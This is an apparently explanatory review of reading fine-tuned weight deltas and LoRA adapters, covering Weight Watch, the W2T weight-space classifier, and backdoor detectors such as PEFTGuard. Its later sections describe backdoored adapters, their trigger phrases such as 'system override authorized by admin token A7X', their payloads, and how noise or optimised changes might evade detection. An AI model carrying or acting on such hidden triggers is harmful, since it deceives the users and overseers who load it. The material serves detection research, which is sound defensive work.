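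In an experiment with artificial updates compared at equal norm, the size, concentration and direction of an update all affected whether intruders appeared. An update concentrated in one random direction created intruders in every matrix at the predicted strength. Spreading the update over 16 random directions raised the strength needed to create them by a factor of three, and aligning it with the base matrix's strongest directions prevented them.

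A model can learn a lot without gaining intruders. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, can greatly improve reasoning while barely changing the singular values of the weight matrices. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that these values were nearly identical before and after this training, while supervised fine-tuning distorted them. In *ISO* (2026), the change in singular values amounted to about 2% of the total weight movement after reinforcement learning and 32% after supervised fine-tuning. The contrast may depend on which matrices are examined, because *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found negligible changes in three of the attention matrices after both kinds of training. In either case, someone who compared only the weights' singular values before and after training could miss most of what changed,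 a problem that reading ΔW itself avoids.

### Watching the directions in a running model

A singular vector is a list of thousands of numbers that a person can't interpret directly, so an inspector has to connect it to text to find out what it does. One rough method that needs no prompts is to multiply an output direction by the model's final matrix, which converts internal activations into token scores, and see which tokens score highest. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used this method to look for the word that their poisoned adapters were trained to produce. It suits behaviours that consist of producing particular words, and is less likely to help with others, such as a change in reasoning style.

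Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, connect directions to text by running the model. Their method, Weight Watch, takes only the directions from the weights:

1. In each layer, subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for two matrices, the attention output matrix and the MLP's down-projection. These write directly into the activations that pass from layer to layer.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each difference, which gives 40 per layer.
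3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For every direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activation at any token.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

The method needs no examples of the target behaviour. It relies on the idea that fine-tuning on something unusual creates a direction that ordinary text rarely activates.

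The false positive rate has a simple bound. If n − 1 ordinary conversations have set the range for one direction, the next has a 1/n chance of falling below that range and a 1/n chance of falling above it. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan exclude the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions, and 45,000 conversations give a bound of about 5%. The rates they measured in their backdoor tests were much lower, 0.2% to 0.7% on held-out conversations. The bound assumes that new conversations resemble the earlier ones, so a change in users or topics could cause more false alarms.

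Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine backdoor set-ups in which a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Weight Watch flagged at least 99.8% of triggered completions in seven of them. In an eighth, a fully fine-tuned model with several alternative triggers, it flagged 93.3%. In the LoRA version of that backdoor, it flagged 66.7% of completions and only 27.3% of prompts before the model began its answer. The range of 93% to 100% in the paper's summary excludes this LoRA case.

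Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary conversations and so had already widened the normal range. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they trained a new adapter with rare trigger words, the rate for prompts rose to 52.5% but the rate for completions rose only to 69.7%.

They also tried the method on three models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic. It flagged between 36.2% and 95.4% of the completions to questions about the forgotten material, with false positive rates of up to 1.8%.

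An inspector can also use the same directions to explore a model without looking for a particular behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular chat models, collected the ones that activated each direction most and least, and had GPT-5.1 describe what those conversations had in common. For Qwen 2.5, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama 3.1. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of emoji descriptions correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest user but didn't predict the difference between OLMo and Llama.

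Reading a delta's singular directions can also miss a subject entirely. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet none of the descriptions of OLMo's directions mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political data may not have changed the model's behaviour much, and recommend testing behaviour directly. Alternatively, the data may have changed the model through many weak directions instead of a few strong ones.

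### Does a large singular value mean an important behaviour?

A piece's immediate effect on the layer's output is proportional to its singular value σ times v·x, the component of the input x along the piece's input direction v. A piece with σ = 8 adds 0.8 when that component is 0.1, while a piece with σ = 1 adds 5 when the component is 5. The effect on the model's final output also depends on how later layers process the result.

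Some reinforcement learning results support reading the components with the largest singular values first. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to the weight updates in part of a robot-control model. Keeping only the top four components of each matrix's update preserved nearly all of the performance of the full updates. Removing those four and keeping the rest left the model worse than the base model on five of six benchmarks.

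*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) describes a similar test on language models trained by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects a student's own answers. Keeping only the strongest 1% of directions reproduced 120% and 115% of the improvement on two sets of competition maths problems. However, the test scaled these directions up to match the norm of the full update. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) used the same scaling when testing the single strongest direction. If the kept directions hold a quarter of the squared norm, this scaling doubles their strength. Such tests show that the top directions are enough to produce the improvement when strengthened, but not that they produce it in the actual model.

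The same cut substantially reduced the performance of models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which produced most of the adapters discussed so far. For these models, the top directions could not replace the full update, even when strengthened.

The top singular direction can matter more than its size suggests. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that this direction acts as a switch for reasoning, although it doesn't account for most of the update's squared size. Other updates have no small set of dominant directions. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which compares two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on code, the ten largest singular values accounted for only 10% to 19% of the squared difference in each layer.

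The largest new direction in a fine-tuned model isn't necessarily the one that carries the new skill. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' maths model, the strongest intruders were among the ten strongest directions in their matrices, but shrinking them by 70% barely affected the model's maths performance. Their size mainly affected how much they damaged its other abilities.

Weaker directions can also be the most important ones to inspect. In one of the backdoored models that Zhong and Raghunathan examined in detail, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it was only the 12th strongest in its matrix, so an inspector who checked only the top ten would have missed it.

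Two updates can be equally concentrated and still differ in how much their smaller components matter. *SpectralLoRA* (Singh, 2026) shows this with a different decomposition, the cosine transform used in image compression. Across four language tasks and two small models, about a third of the coefficients always accounted for 90% of the update's squared size. Keeping only the largest 10% of coefficients lowered one model's score by 2 percentage points on sentiment classification and 7 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but raised it by 3 on paraphrase detection. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the concentration of the update didn't predict the change in score.

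An inspector who can run the model can rank the pieces of a delta better by multiplying each singular value by the typical size of v·x on relevant prompts. This would lower the rank of pieces that have large singular values but that real inputs rarely activate. It would still miss a backdoor direction if none of the prompts contained the trigger.

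## Predicting an adapter's behaviour from its weights

An inspector who reads singular values and directions has to judge which ones matter. The alternative is to train a weight-space classifier on many adapters with known properties, so that it can predict a property of a new adapter.

The approach predates LoRA. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) trained 120,000 convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, and predicted their accuracy from their weights alone. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) used the weights of 16,000 such networks to predict other properties. The initialisation, activation function and optimiser (the rule for updating weights) were generally easier to identify than the training dataset. *Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth, 2021) predicted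 both accuracy and training settings.

The weights contain clear traces of the training settings, which is a problem for predicting behaviour because a classifier will use those traces if they help it predict the label.

### Building a classifier

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a label, and decide how to obtain it for every adapter.
2. Train a population of adapters, varying everything the classifier should learn to ignore.
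3. Split the population into training, validation and test sets, keeping related adapters together.
4. Convert every adapter to a common representation, such as the QR–SVD form.
5. Fit the classifier on the training set, and choose its settings and decision threshold on the validation set.
6. Measure its performance on the test set.

Han and colleagues trained four main populations of adapters for W2T, with very different labels. All the adapters have rank 8 and modify only the query and value matrices.

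| Population | Base model | Training data for each adapter | Adapters | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 21 photos of one celebrity | 10,177 | 40 attributes of the person |
| CUB | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | One photo of a bird | 11,788 | 312 attributes of the bird |
| GoEmotions | Llama-3.2-3B | One short text | 20,000 | 28 emotion categories |
| ARC-Easy | Llama-3.2-3B | A full set of school science questions | 10,000 | Measured accuracy |

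The first three labels take little work to collect because they come from existing dataset annotations. But they describe the training data, not the adapted model. An adapter trained on photos of a man with glasses gets the label "eyeglasses" even if the training failed and the model never draws glasses.

Measured labels describe what the model does, but getting them requires running every adapter. Putterman and colleagues labelled 3,900 image adapters with CLIP scores, which measure how well generated images match their prompts. Each adapter took 660 passes through the image model, or about 2.6 million in total. This computation is worthwhile if the aim is to predict behaviour, because a classifier trained on labels that describe an adapter's training data may only learn to recognise that data.

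### Varying the training settings

If 90% of the harmful adapters in a population were trained with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 90% of the benign ones with 1 × 10⁻⁴, a classifier that detects only the learning rate would be right 90% of the time. Such a difference in learning rates can easily arise by accident, for example when a researcher trains the harmful adapters and downloads the benign ones.

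One solution is to use the same settings for every adapter. Putterman and colleagues did this for 2,046 adapters trained on subsets of ten image classes, varying only the random seed and the training images. The classifier then can't infer the label from the settings, but it may fail on adapters that were trained differently.

The other solution is to draw the settings at random, independently of the label. In Han and colleagues' CelebA population, the learning rate ranges from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³ and the number of training steps from 100 to 200. Random settings are usually better for a classifier that has to work on other people's adapters, although training it takes more adapters. Either way, each adapter should start from its own random seed. If they all start from the same random A, their raw factors line up, and the classifier may depend on an alignment that other people's adapters won't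 have.

### Splitting the population

A random split into training and test sets works only if the adapters are unrelated. If two adapters come from photos of the same person and one is in the training set, a classifier can label the other by recognising the person. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a benchmark study of ordinary tabular data, found that duplicates shared between training and test sets raised scores by up to 4.8 points, with large differences between datasets. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a grouped split, which puts all the items in a related group on the same side.

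For adapters, a group could be everything trained on the same person, document or source dataset, and every checkpoint from the same training run. The split should also come before any step that learns from the data, such as standardising the features or choosing a template adapter to align the others with. The same playbook advises resampling whole groups when estimating a result's uncertainty, because ten adapters trained on the same person are not independent tests.

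Han and colleagues split the training and test sets by checkpoint. In CelebA, each celebrity has only one adapter, so no celebrity appears in both sets. CUB has about 59 adapters for each of its 200 species, so nearly every species in the test set will also be in the training set. The classifier can therefore predict a bird's attributes partly by recognising its species, and it may score lower on species it has never seen.

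### How W2T works

W2T turns the singular components of an adapter into tokens and processes them with a Transformer, much as a language model processes words:

1. For each piece of each adapted matrix, one learned layer compresses the output direction u and another compresses the input direction v. They need separate layers because they belong to different spaces. A third layer combines the results into a vector z.
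2. A small network takes log(1 + σ), where σ is the piece's singular value, and produces two vectors, γ and β. The token is τ = z ⊙ (1 + tanh γ) + β, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the singular value can scale each entry of z by anything from 0 to 2, and β then shifts it.
3. A rank-level Transformer compares the tokens within one matrix. W2T then averages them, weighting each by its share of the singular values.
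4. Each matrix now has one token. W2T adds learned vectors that identify its layer and its type, such as query or value.
5. A position-level Transformer compares the matrices with one another.
6. A weighted average with learned weights combines them into one vector for the whole adapter, from which a final layer makes the prediction.

Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, so a rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices modifies 56 matrices and gives 448 initial tokens. The rank-level stage reduces these to 56 tokens, and the last stage reduces those to one vector.

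Removing either Transformer made the CelebA predictions slightly worse. Replacing the singular components with flattened B and A matrices made them almost as bad as those of networks that use raw factors. W2T's CelebA version is also the smallest network, with 17.8 million parameters compared with 23.2 million for GLNet and 39.9 to 77.8 million for the others, so its advantage doesn't come from size.

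The averaging in step 3 could be a weakness for safety work because it gives little weight to components with small singular values. Zhong and Raghunathan found that the direction that reveals a backdoor can be one of these weak components. The rank-level Transformer can pass information from a weak component to a strong one before the averaging, but it will learn to do so only if that helps it predict the training labels.

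### What the predictions achieved

Han and colleagues compared W2T with GLNet and three networks that take raw factors as input: a plain network (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN) and an image Transformer (ViT). The table shows test results averaged over five runs.

| Method | CelebA AUC | CUB AUC | GoEmotions AUC | Correlation with ARC-Easy accuracy | Retrieval, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
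| MLP | 0.516 | 0.478 | 0.494 | 0.72 | 27.8 |
| CNN | 0.607 | 0.502 | 0.518 | 0.89 | 24.5 |
| ViT | 0.491 | 0.504 | 0.498 | 0.92 | 25.3 |
| GLNet | 0.895 | 0.698 | 0.478 | 0.93 | 44.0 |
| W2T | 0.896 | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.99 | 65.7 |
| Cosine similarity of raw weights | – | – | – | – | 35.7 |

W2T and GLNet are practically tied on CelebA. W2T has a small lead on CUB and is the only method clearly above chance on GoEmotions.

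A good AUC doesn't guarantee good yes-or-no answers. W2T's F1 score, which is high only when a classifier finds most true cases and raises few false alarms, averaged 50% across the CelebA attributes, 18% on CUB and 6% on GoEmotions. Accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is. W2T was right 96.4% of the time about whether a celebrity wears a necklace, while the best photo classifier in the comparison scored 89.0%. But an adapter counts as positive only if most of its photos show a necklace, which is probably rare, so a classifier that always answered "no" might also do very well. Han and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores directly.

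W2T's ARC-Easy correlation of 0.99 looks like the strongest result, but it may depend heavily on a few adapters. The MLP's predictions were off by an average of only 1.29 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for W2T, but their correlation was 0.72 and their root mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 3.31 points. This suggests that most adapters had similar accuracy and a few were far from the rest. Predicting those few accurately raises the correlation considerably. W2T's rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was slightly lower at 0.95.

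The retrieval test used a W2T model that Han and colleagues trained only to predict ARC-Easy accuracy. They gave it 600 query adapters, each trained on 1 to 256 examples from one of four tasks, and ranked a gallery of 1,296 adapters by similarity to each query. NDCG@10 scores the top ten results, giving correct ones more weight near the top, and is 100 if all ten come from the same task as the query. Each task makes up about a quarter of the gallery, so a random order would score about 25.

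W2T scored 99.1 on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of questions from the same collection as ARC-Easy. It scored 88.0 on the programming task MBPP and 50.8 on the reading task BoolQ. On the maths task GSM8K it scored 25.0, which is no better than a random order and below the 33.4 of plain cosine similarity. The average of 65.7 is the same as the figure Han and colleagues give for queries trained on 64 examples. Their figures for all six query sizes average 61.2.

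Han and colleagues attribute the GSM8K result to a mismatch between that task and the one the encoder was trained on. Training length may also play a part. ARC-Challenge and MBPP have much smaller training sets than BoolQ and GSM8K, so their gallery adapters had fewer training steps and may resemble the briefly trained queries more. GLNet shows the same split, with scores of 78 and 81 on the two small tasks but 0 and 17 on the two large ones. Training length can't explain everything, because W2T also has to distinguish ARC-Challenge from MBPP, but training all the gallery adapters for the same number of steps would show how much it matters.

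### Why image adapters look easier to read

The experiments can't establish whether language adapters reveal less about their training data than image adapters do. The result drops from 0.896 on CelebA to 0.613 on GoEmotions, but the populations differ in much more than the type of model.

The biggest difference is probably the amount of training. Each CelebA adapter trained on 21 photos for at least 100 steps, at a learning rate of at least 10⁻⁴. Each GoEmotions adapter trained on one short text for one to four passes, at a learning rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁴. If each pass was one step, multiplying steps by learning rate gives at least 0.01 for every CelebA adapter and at most 0.0012 for every GoEmotions adapter. By this rough measure, the most lightly trained image adapter had about eight times as much training as the most heavily trained language adapter.

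The labels differ too. Most photos of a person show whether they have grey hair, and this affects what the adapter must learn to draw. The emotion in one short comment is partly a matter of opinion, and a model can learn to reproduce the comment without learning anything general about the emotion. CUB lies between the two, with a single photo per adapter but at least 100 training steps, and its AUC is also between theirs.

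The 0.99 correlation with accuracy also came from language adapters, so their weights can be read in at least some cases. The gap does show that good results on faces are weak evidence that a classifier will work on language adapters. A fairer comparison would train each language adapter for a hundred steps or more on many texts that share an emotion. If the AUC rose to near the CelebA level, the amount of training would explain most of the original gap.

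### Finding directions in a population of faces

The largest of these populations has about 65,000 face adapters for an image generator based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) trained each adapter at rank 1 on synthetic pictures of one person, generated from a labelled CelebA photo. Each adapter has about 100,000 numbers, which they reduced to 1,000 using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which the adapters vary most.

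They then fitted a linear classifier for each attribute, such as gender or narrow eyes. Each classifier defines a direction in weight space, so they could also edit an adapter by adding a multiple of that direction to its weights. To test the edits, they held out 100 people and all of their roughly 1,000 adapters.

The edits changed the intended attribute and mostly preserved the person's identity. After an edit for narrow eyes, the new images had an average similarity of 0.72 to the originals, as measured by a face-recognition network. Prompting for narrow eyes scored 0.52, and Concept Sliders, an existing method that trains a separate adapter for each attribute, scored 0.53. For gender, the scores were 0.45, 0.39 and 0.33 respectively. In a user study, 25 participants preferred the weight edits to Concept Sliders 72% of the time and to prompting 87% of the time.

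These edits provide evidence that classification scores can't, because moving along a direction that only reflected the learning rate would be unlikely to narrow a person's eyes. Edits can also reveal that a classifier has learned the wrong thing. The direction for a goatee relied on skin colour when there were only 100 principal components, and with 10,000 it could also change eye colour or clothes. Attributes that often occur together, such as being male and having a beard, had similar directions, though the overlap shrank as Dravid and colleagues added more adapters.

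Raw factors did badly in other studies, so their success here is surprising. The success of a linear method suggests that the factors were already aligned, as they would be if every run had started from the same values. If so, the directions might fail on face adapters from another source unless an inspector first converted those adapters to a canonical form.

### Does a learned representation help?

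Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, used the same face adapters to test whether a nonlinear representation is better than the raw weights. They trained an autoencoder on about 5,734 of 8,192 adapters, without attribute labels. The autoencoder is a network that converts an adapter to an internal code and then reconstructs the adapter from that code. The code has 79,872 numbers and the adapter has 99,648, so the autoencoder reorganises the weights more than it compresses them.

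For each attribute, they fitted a direction in the code by ridge regression, a linear method that favours small coefficients. Moving along the direction for baldness gradually removed a person's hair, although only 2.5% of the population was bald. The directions that best separated held-out adapters generally gave the cleanest edits. Those for Male and Eyeglasses worked well, while the one for Oval Face, which had a much lower AUC, barely changed the picture. The code wasn't necessary for the baldness edit, since applying the same method directly to the raw weights gave a similar result.

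The code tolerated noise better than the raw weights did. When Grävinghoff and colleagues added random noise equal to 75% of the standard deviation of each space, most of the adapters changed in raw weight space stopped producing faces, while those changed through the code still produced recognisable people. One autoencoder could also handle both rank-1 and rank-2 adapters, but by a standard measure of visual difference, its rank-1 reconstructions were about 32% further from the originals than the rank-1 model's.

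The noise result is useful for generating adapters but could be a drawback for inspecting them. The autoencoder has only learned to produce face adapters, so it may turn an unusual adapter into an ordinary one and lose the feature an inspector is looking for. A single pass through the rank-1 model visibly changed the images, and changed them more than the next nine passes combined.

The AUCs in this study are also optimistic, as Grävinghoff and colleagues acknowledge. The full collection covers only 9,256 people, with a median of six adapters each, and they split the data by adapter. If they drew their sample at random, a test adapter with five others of the same person in the full collection had about a 37% chance of having at least one of them in the training set. Splitting the full collection in the same way would raise this to over 99%. With 5,734 training adapters and 79,872 coefficients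 to fit, many directions match the training labels perfectly, so the one they found may not be the only direction that produces the attribute.

### Behaviour, data or recipe

A correct prediction can depend on the behaviour the weights produce, the data the developer trained on, or the training recipe. These are usually correlated, since the data and the recipe produce the behaviour, but the correlation no longer holds when someone trains an adapter differently.

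Putterman and colleagues trained 2,000 adapters for Qwen2 1.5B, a small language model, on random subsets of 19 sources of science questions, with random training settings. A classifier that received only singular values predicted accuracy on ARC-Challenge with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.983. GLNet, which also has access to the directions, reached 0.987. But the classifier with singular values was right only 55.1% of the time when predicting which sources an adapter had been trained on. On average, each source was missing from 52.6% of the adapters, so always answering "missing" would have done almost as well. The best method reached 62.5%.

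The classifier could therefore predict performance with almost no information about the data, probably by picking up differences in training settings. The learning rate varied by a factor of 100, which strongly affects both the size of the update and how well the model learns. The same explanation may apply to the 0.99 correlation that Han and colleagues found, because all of their ARC-Easy adapters used the same data and differed only in their settings and random seeds. Such a predictor is still useful for choosing among adapters from a similar population, but it might give a high score to an adapter trained with good settings on questions with wrong answers.

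Two classifiers can also predict the same label from different evidence. Putterman and colleagues used theirs to predict how many image classes, from one to ten, an adapter had been trained on. GLNet was right 46.8% of the time and the singular-value classifier 73.1%. GLNet could identify each individual class with 90.4% accuracy, and the researchers calculated that counting the classes it identified would give the right total 46.1% of the time, close to its actual score. The singular-value classifier identified individual classes with only 65.6% accuracy, so counting them would have given the right total 21% of the time. It must have used something else, probably the overall size of the update.

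The easiest control is to predict the label from the learning rate, number of steps and other training settings alone. If this works as well as the weight-space classifier, there is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything beyond those settings. When the settings are unknown, the adapter's norm and singular values can roughly substitute for them, though they may also carry information about the behaviour.

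Stronger controls need new test adapters, chosen so that the three explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test adapters | If it relies on behaviour | If it relies on data | If it relies on the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical settings for adapters with and without the behaviour | Correct | Correct | Chance |
| Identical settings, and the behaviour comes from unfamiliar data | Correct | Likely to fail | Chance |
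| The data contains the behaviour, but the model doesn't show it | Predicts "absent" | Predicts "present" | Depends on the settings |

The third test is the most informative and the hardest to set up. To produce adapters that haven't learned the behaviour, it is better to keep the settings fixed and add examples that teach the opposite behaviour than to train for only a few steps, which would change the recipe. Each model should then be run to confirm that the behaviour is absent. For ARC-Easy, a researcher could replace some correct answers with wrong ones, keep everything else the same, and check whether the predicted accuracy falls along with the measured accuracy.

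Which explanation matters depends on what the inspector wants to know. Someone checking whether an adapter was trained on private photos wants a classifier that detects the training data, even if the model never reproduces the photos. If the question is whether an adapter is safe to load, the classifier needs to detect the behaviour, including when it comes from data and settings the classifier wasn't trained on.

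## Screening shared adapters for hidden triggers

A tester can measure how well an adapter answers science questions by running it on a few hundred of them. A backdoor is much harder to find this way because the tester doesn't know the trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 125 trillion possible three-token sequences, and an adapter that reacts to only one of them behaves normally on all the others. Some backdoors need several phrases at once. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which proposes a defence against backdoored adapters, describes a composite attack that works only when a prompt contains "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024" together, so testing each phrase separately would not reveal it.

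A phrase that resembles a backdoor's trigger can sometimes activate it. Lelle's strongly poisoned 1.5B adapters, whose trigger cited the internet standard RFC 8472, also reacted to citations of other RFCs 96% of the time, but to similar citations of other standards, such as ISO's, only 17% of the time. A set of test phrases that included other RFC citations separated every poisoned adapter from the clean ones. Without RFC citations, the tests caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters at a threshold that gave no false alarms. When Lelle used a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the backdoor reacted to small variations of that phrase but to none of the other categories of test phrase. A tester can't know in advance whether an adapter's backdoor will react to a broad group of related phrases or only to close variations of its trigger.

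Hidden triggers matter more in adapters than in complete models because people take more chances with adapters. Liu, Zhong and colleagues say in *LoRATK* that a language model from an unknown publisher rarely attracts many users, but people will try an unknown adapter because doing so is very easy. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight language models in general. The two detectors described below scan only adapters, and neither has to run the language model.

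### Why a trigger might leave a trace in the weights

Sun and colleagues start from the fact that an adapter contains everything the fine-tuning added, so a backdoored adapter must differ somehow from a benign one. A detector can use this difference only if it looks similar from one adapter to the next. As a first check, they plotted the query-matrix updates from RoBERTa adapters with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data onto a plane so that similar items are close together. The benign and backdoored adapters separated to some extent in every layer.

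Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) give a more specific reason in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*. A rule such as "when this word appears, output HACKED" is much simpler than an ordinary task, so they expect it to dominate the update and concentrate it in a few strong directions. This would raise the top singular value's share and lower the spectral entropy.

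Lelle's results for the 1.5B model contradict this. Measures of how much a few singular values dominate had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. Update size was far more informative, and the best statistic was its variation across the adapter's 196 matrices. Lelle had only four clean adapters, but the contrast between the two kinds of statistic is large.

The payload, the output that the trigger produces, might explain the disagreement. Lelle's backdoor makes the adapter answer "BENIGN", which it already does for many ordinary prompts. For a backdoor that outputs "HACKED", the model has to learn a response it would otherwise never give, which may require a strong new direction. Planting one payload in each of two otherwise identical adapters would test this explanation.

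### How PEFTGuard works

PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues' detector, computes the product BA for each adapted matrix and stacks the results into one array. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so its query and value updates form an array of 64 × 4,096 × 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A rank-16 adapter stores the same updates in 8.4 million. PEFTGuard uses the full product because different pairs of B and A can represent the same update, and because the product has the same shape at every rank.

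A convolutional layer then scans the array for local patterns and shrinks it, and fully connected layers label the adapter benign or backdoored. Accuracy depends heavily on how the array is shrunk. On one set of news adapters, Sun and colleagues replaced the convolution with average pooling, which reduces each region of a matrix to its mean, and accuracy fell from 98.33% to 50%, no better than guessing. Max pooling, which keeps the largest entry in each region, reached 89.33%. Averaging cancels positive entries against negative ones, so part of the signal may lie in a few unusually large entries.

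### PADBench and detection by attack

The training data come from PADBench, Sun and colleagues' collection of 13,300 adapters. They poisoned 5% of the training examples for each backdoored adapter. Most of the benchmark consists of groups of 250 benign and 250 backdoored adapters that share a base model, a dataset, an adapter type and a kind of trigger. Sun and colleagues train a separate classifier for each group, typically using 360 adapters for training, 40 for validation and 100 for testing. In one group, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy and 200 were enough for 100%.

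The most detailed results are for Llama-2-7B adapters that sort news articles by topic or film reviews by sentiment. When the trigger is present, the news adapters output "World" and the film adapters output "positive". The table shows the classifier's average accuracy over three training runs; guessing would score 50%.

| Trigger | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sentence | 98.33% | 99.33% |
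| A rare word, such as "cf" or "mn" | 100% | 100% |
| A fixed grammatical structure | 99.33% | 99.00% |
| Text rewritten in biblical style | 100% | 99.67% |

Accuracy was also 100% on a question-answering dataset, where the payload was the word "idiot", and on two instruction-following datasets, where the trigger made the model produce toxic text. New classifiers for seven different base models had accuracies from 98.33% to 100%. Classifiers for an image model and for a model that handles images and text scored above 99%.

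Sun and colleagues compared PEFTGuard with four earlier detectors on RoBERTa adapters that classify film reviews:

| Detector | Film reviews | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | 50% | Not applicable |
| AttenTD | 50% | Not applicable |
| PICCOLO | 76% | Not applicable |
| MNTD | 88% | 51% |
| PEFTGuard | 99% | 100% |

The 50% scores partly reflect a poor fit between the tools and the test. T-Miner was designed for an older type of network, and AttenTD tries single words as triggers, while these adapters react to a whole sentence. MNTD is the most useful comparison because it also trains a classifier on many models. It sends each model learned queries and classifies the model's internal responses. This works fairly well when the model chooses between two labels, but is close to chance when the model writes free text. Since the queries are unlikely to contain the trigger, a backdoored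 text generator may respond to all of them normally.

### Unfamiliar triggers, adapter types and ranks

Sun and colleagues tested whether PEFTGuard detects backdoors it wasn't trained on. They trained a classifier on each of the four news triggers and tested it on the other three. Each cell gives the accuracy, with the AUC in brackets.

| Trigger in the test adapters | Trained on fixed sentence | Trained on rare word | Trained on grammar | Trained on biblical style |
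|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98.33% (0.996) | 50.00% (0.670) | 61.33% (0.845) | 50.00% (0.718) |
| Rare word | 54.33% (0.851) | 100% (1.000) | 56.67% (0.828) | 50.00% (0.795) |
| Grammar | 54.33% (0.892) | 50.00% (0.722) | 99.33% (0.998) | 50.00% (0.849) |
| Biblical style | 64.33% (0.965) | 50.00% (0.662) | 95.33% (0.986) | 100% (1.000) |

Only the classifier trained on the grammatical trigger worked well on another trigger, the biblical style. The four groups share their benign adapters, so an accuracy of exactly 50% probably means that the classifier labelled the benign adapters correctly but also labelled every unfamiliar backdoor benign. The AUCs are all above chance, so unfamiliar backdoors tended to score higher than benign adapters, but they usually stayed below the threshold.

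Training on three triggers helped considerably. Sun and colleagues also added contrastive learning, which pushes the network to represent adapters of the same class similarly, and averaged the parameters of three classifiers. Accuracy on the remaining trigger then ranged from 90% to 95%. For the grammatical trigger it was 91%, compared with 68% without averaging, 74% without contrastive learning, and at most 59% with only two triggers in the training data. The new backdoors still differed from those in the training data only in their trigger, because all the adapters classified news and all the backdoors produced the answer "World".

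PEFTGuard also worked on most other kinds of adapter. After training on ordinary LoRA adapters, it correctly classified at least 99% of adapters of each of three other types: QLoRA, which uses a compressed base model, LoRA+, which trains B faster than A, and DoRA. On AdaLoRA, its accuracy was 50% and its AUC was 0.000. An AUC of zero means that every backdoored adapter scored lower than every benign one, so the classifier separated the two groups perfectly but with the scores reversed. Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank leads to different backdoor patterns. An inspector without labelled AdaLoRA adapters couldn't use these scores, because they wouldn't know to flip them.

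Changes in adapter rank made little difference to the classifier's score. A classifier trained on rank-256 adapters scored at least 98.67% on adapters of ranks 8 to 1,024 and 96% on those of rank 2,048. This matters because most of PADBench uses rank 256, while shared adapters often have a much lower rank.

Random noise didn't hide a backdoor either. Sun and colleagues added increasing amounts of it to backdoored film-review adapters, and PEFTGuard still flagged all of them. With the strongest noise in one series, the adapters' accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.6% and their attack success rate from 99.9% to 79.3%, so an attacker would ruin the adapter before escaping detection. But the test covers only backdoored adapters, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that noise makes any adapter look backdoored to PEFTGuard. Adding the same noise to benign adapters would settle the question. Changes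 that an attacker optimises against a copy of the detector are a greater threat than random noise.

### The spectral detector

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use far less information. The first version of their detector examined one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, layer 21 of 28:

1. Add together the updates to the query, key, value and output matrices.
2. Compute the sum's top singular value, Frobenius norm, top-value share, spectral entropy and kurtosis.
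3. Convert each statistic to a z-score, its distance from the average of 400 benign adapters in standard deviations.
4. Squash each z-score to a number between 0 and 1.
5. Compute a weighted sum, with weights from logistic regression, and flag the adapter if the result exceeds 0.718.

The detector wrongly flagged one of 50 benign adapters and missed two of 50 poisoned ones, none of which it had seen before. Its false positive rate was therefore exactly 2%, which the abstract of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* slightly understates as less than 2%.

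Two details in this version don't work as written. The key and value matrices of Llama-3.2-3B have only a third as many rows as the query and output matrices, so the four updates can't be added directly. The paper's worked example also lists a share of 0.92, but its top singular value of 8.5 and Frobenius norm of 12.3 limit the share to about 0.48. The example therefore can't describe a real adapter, though it does show how the scoring works.

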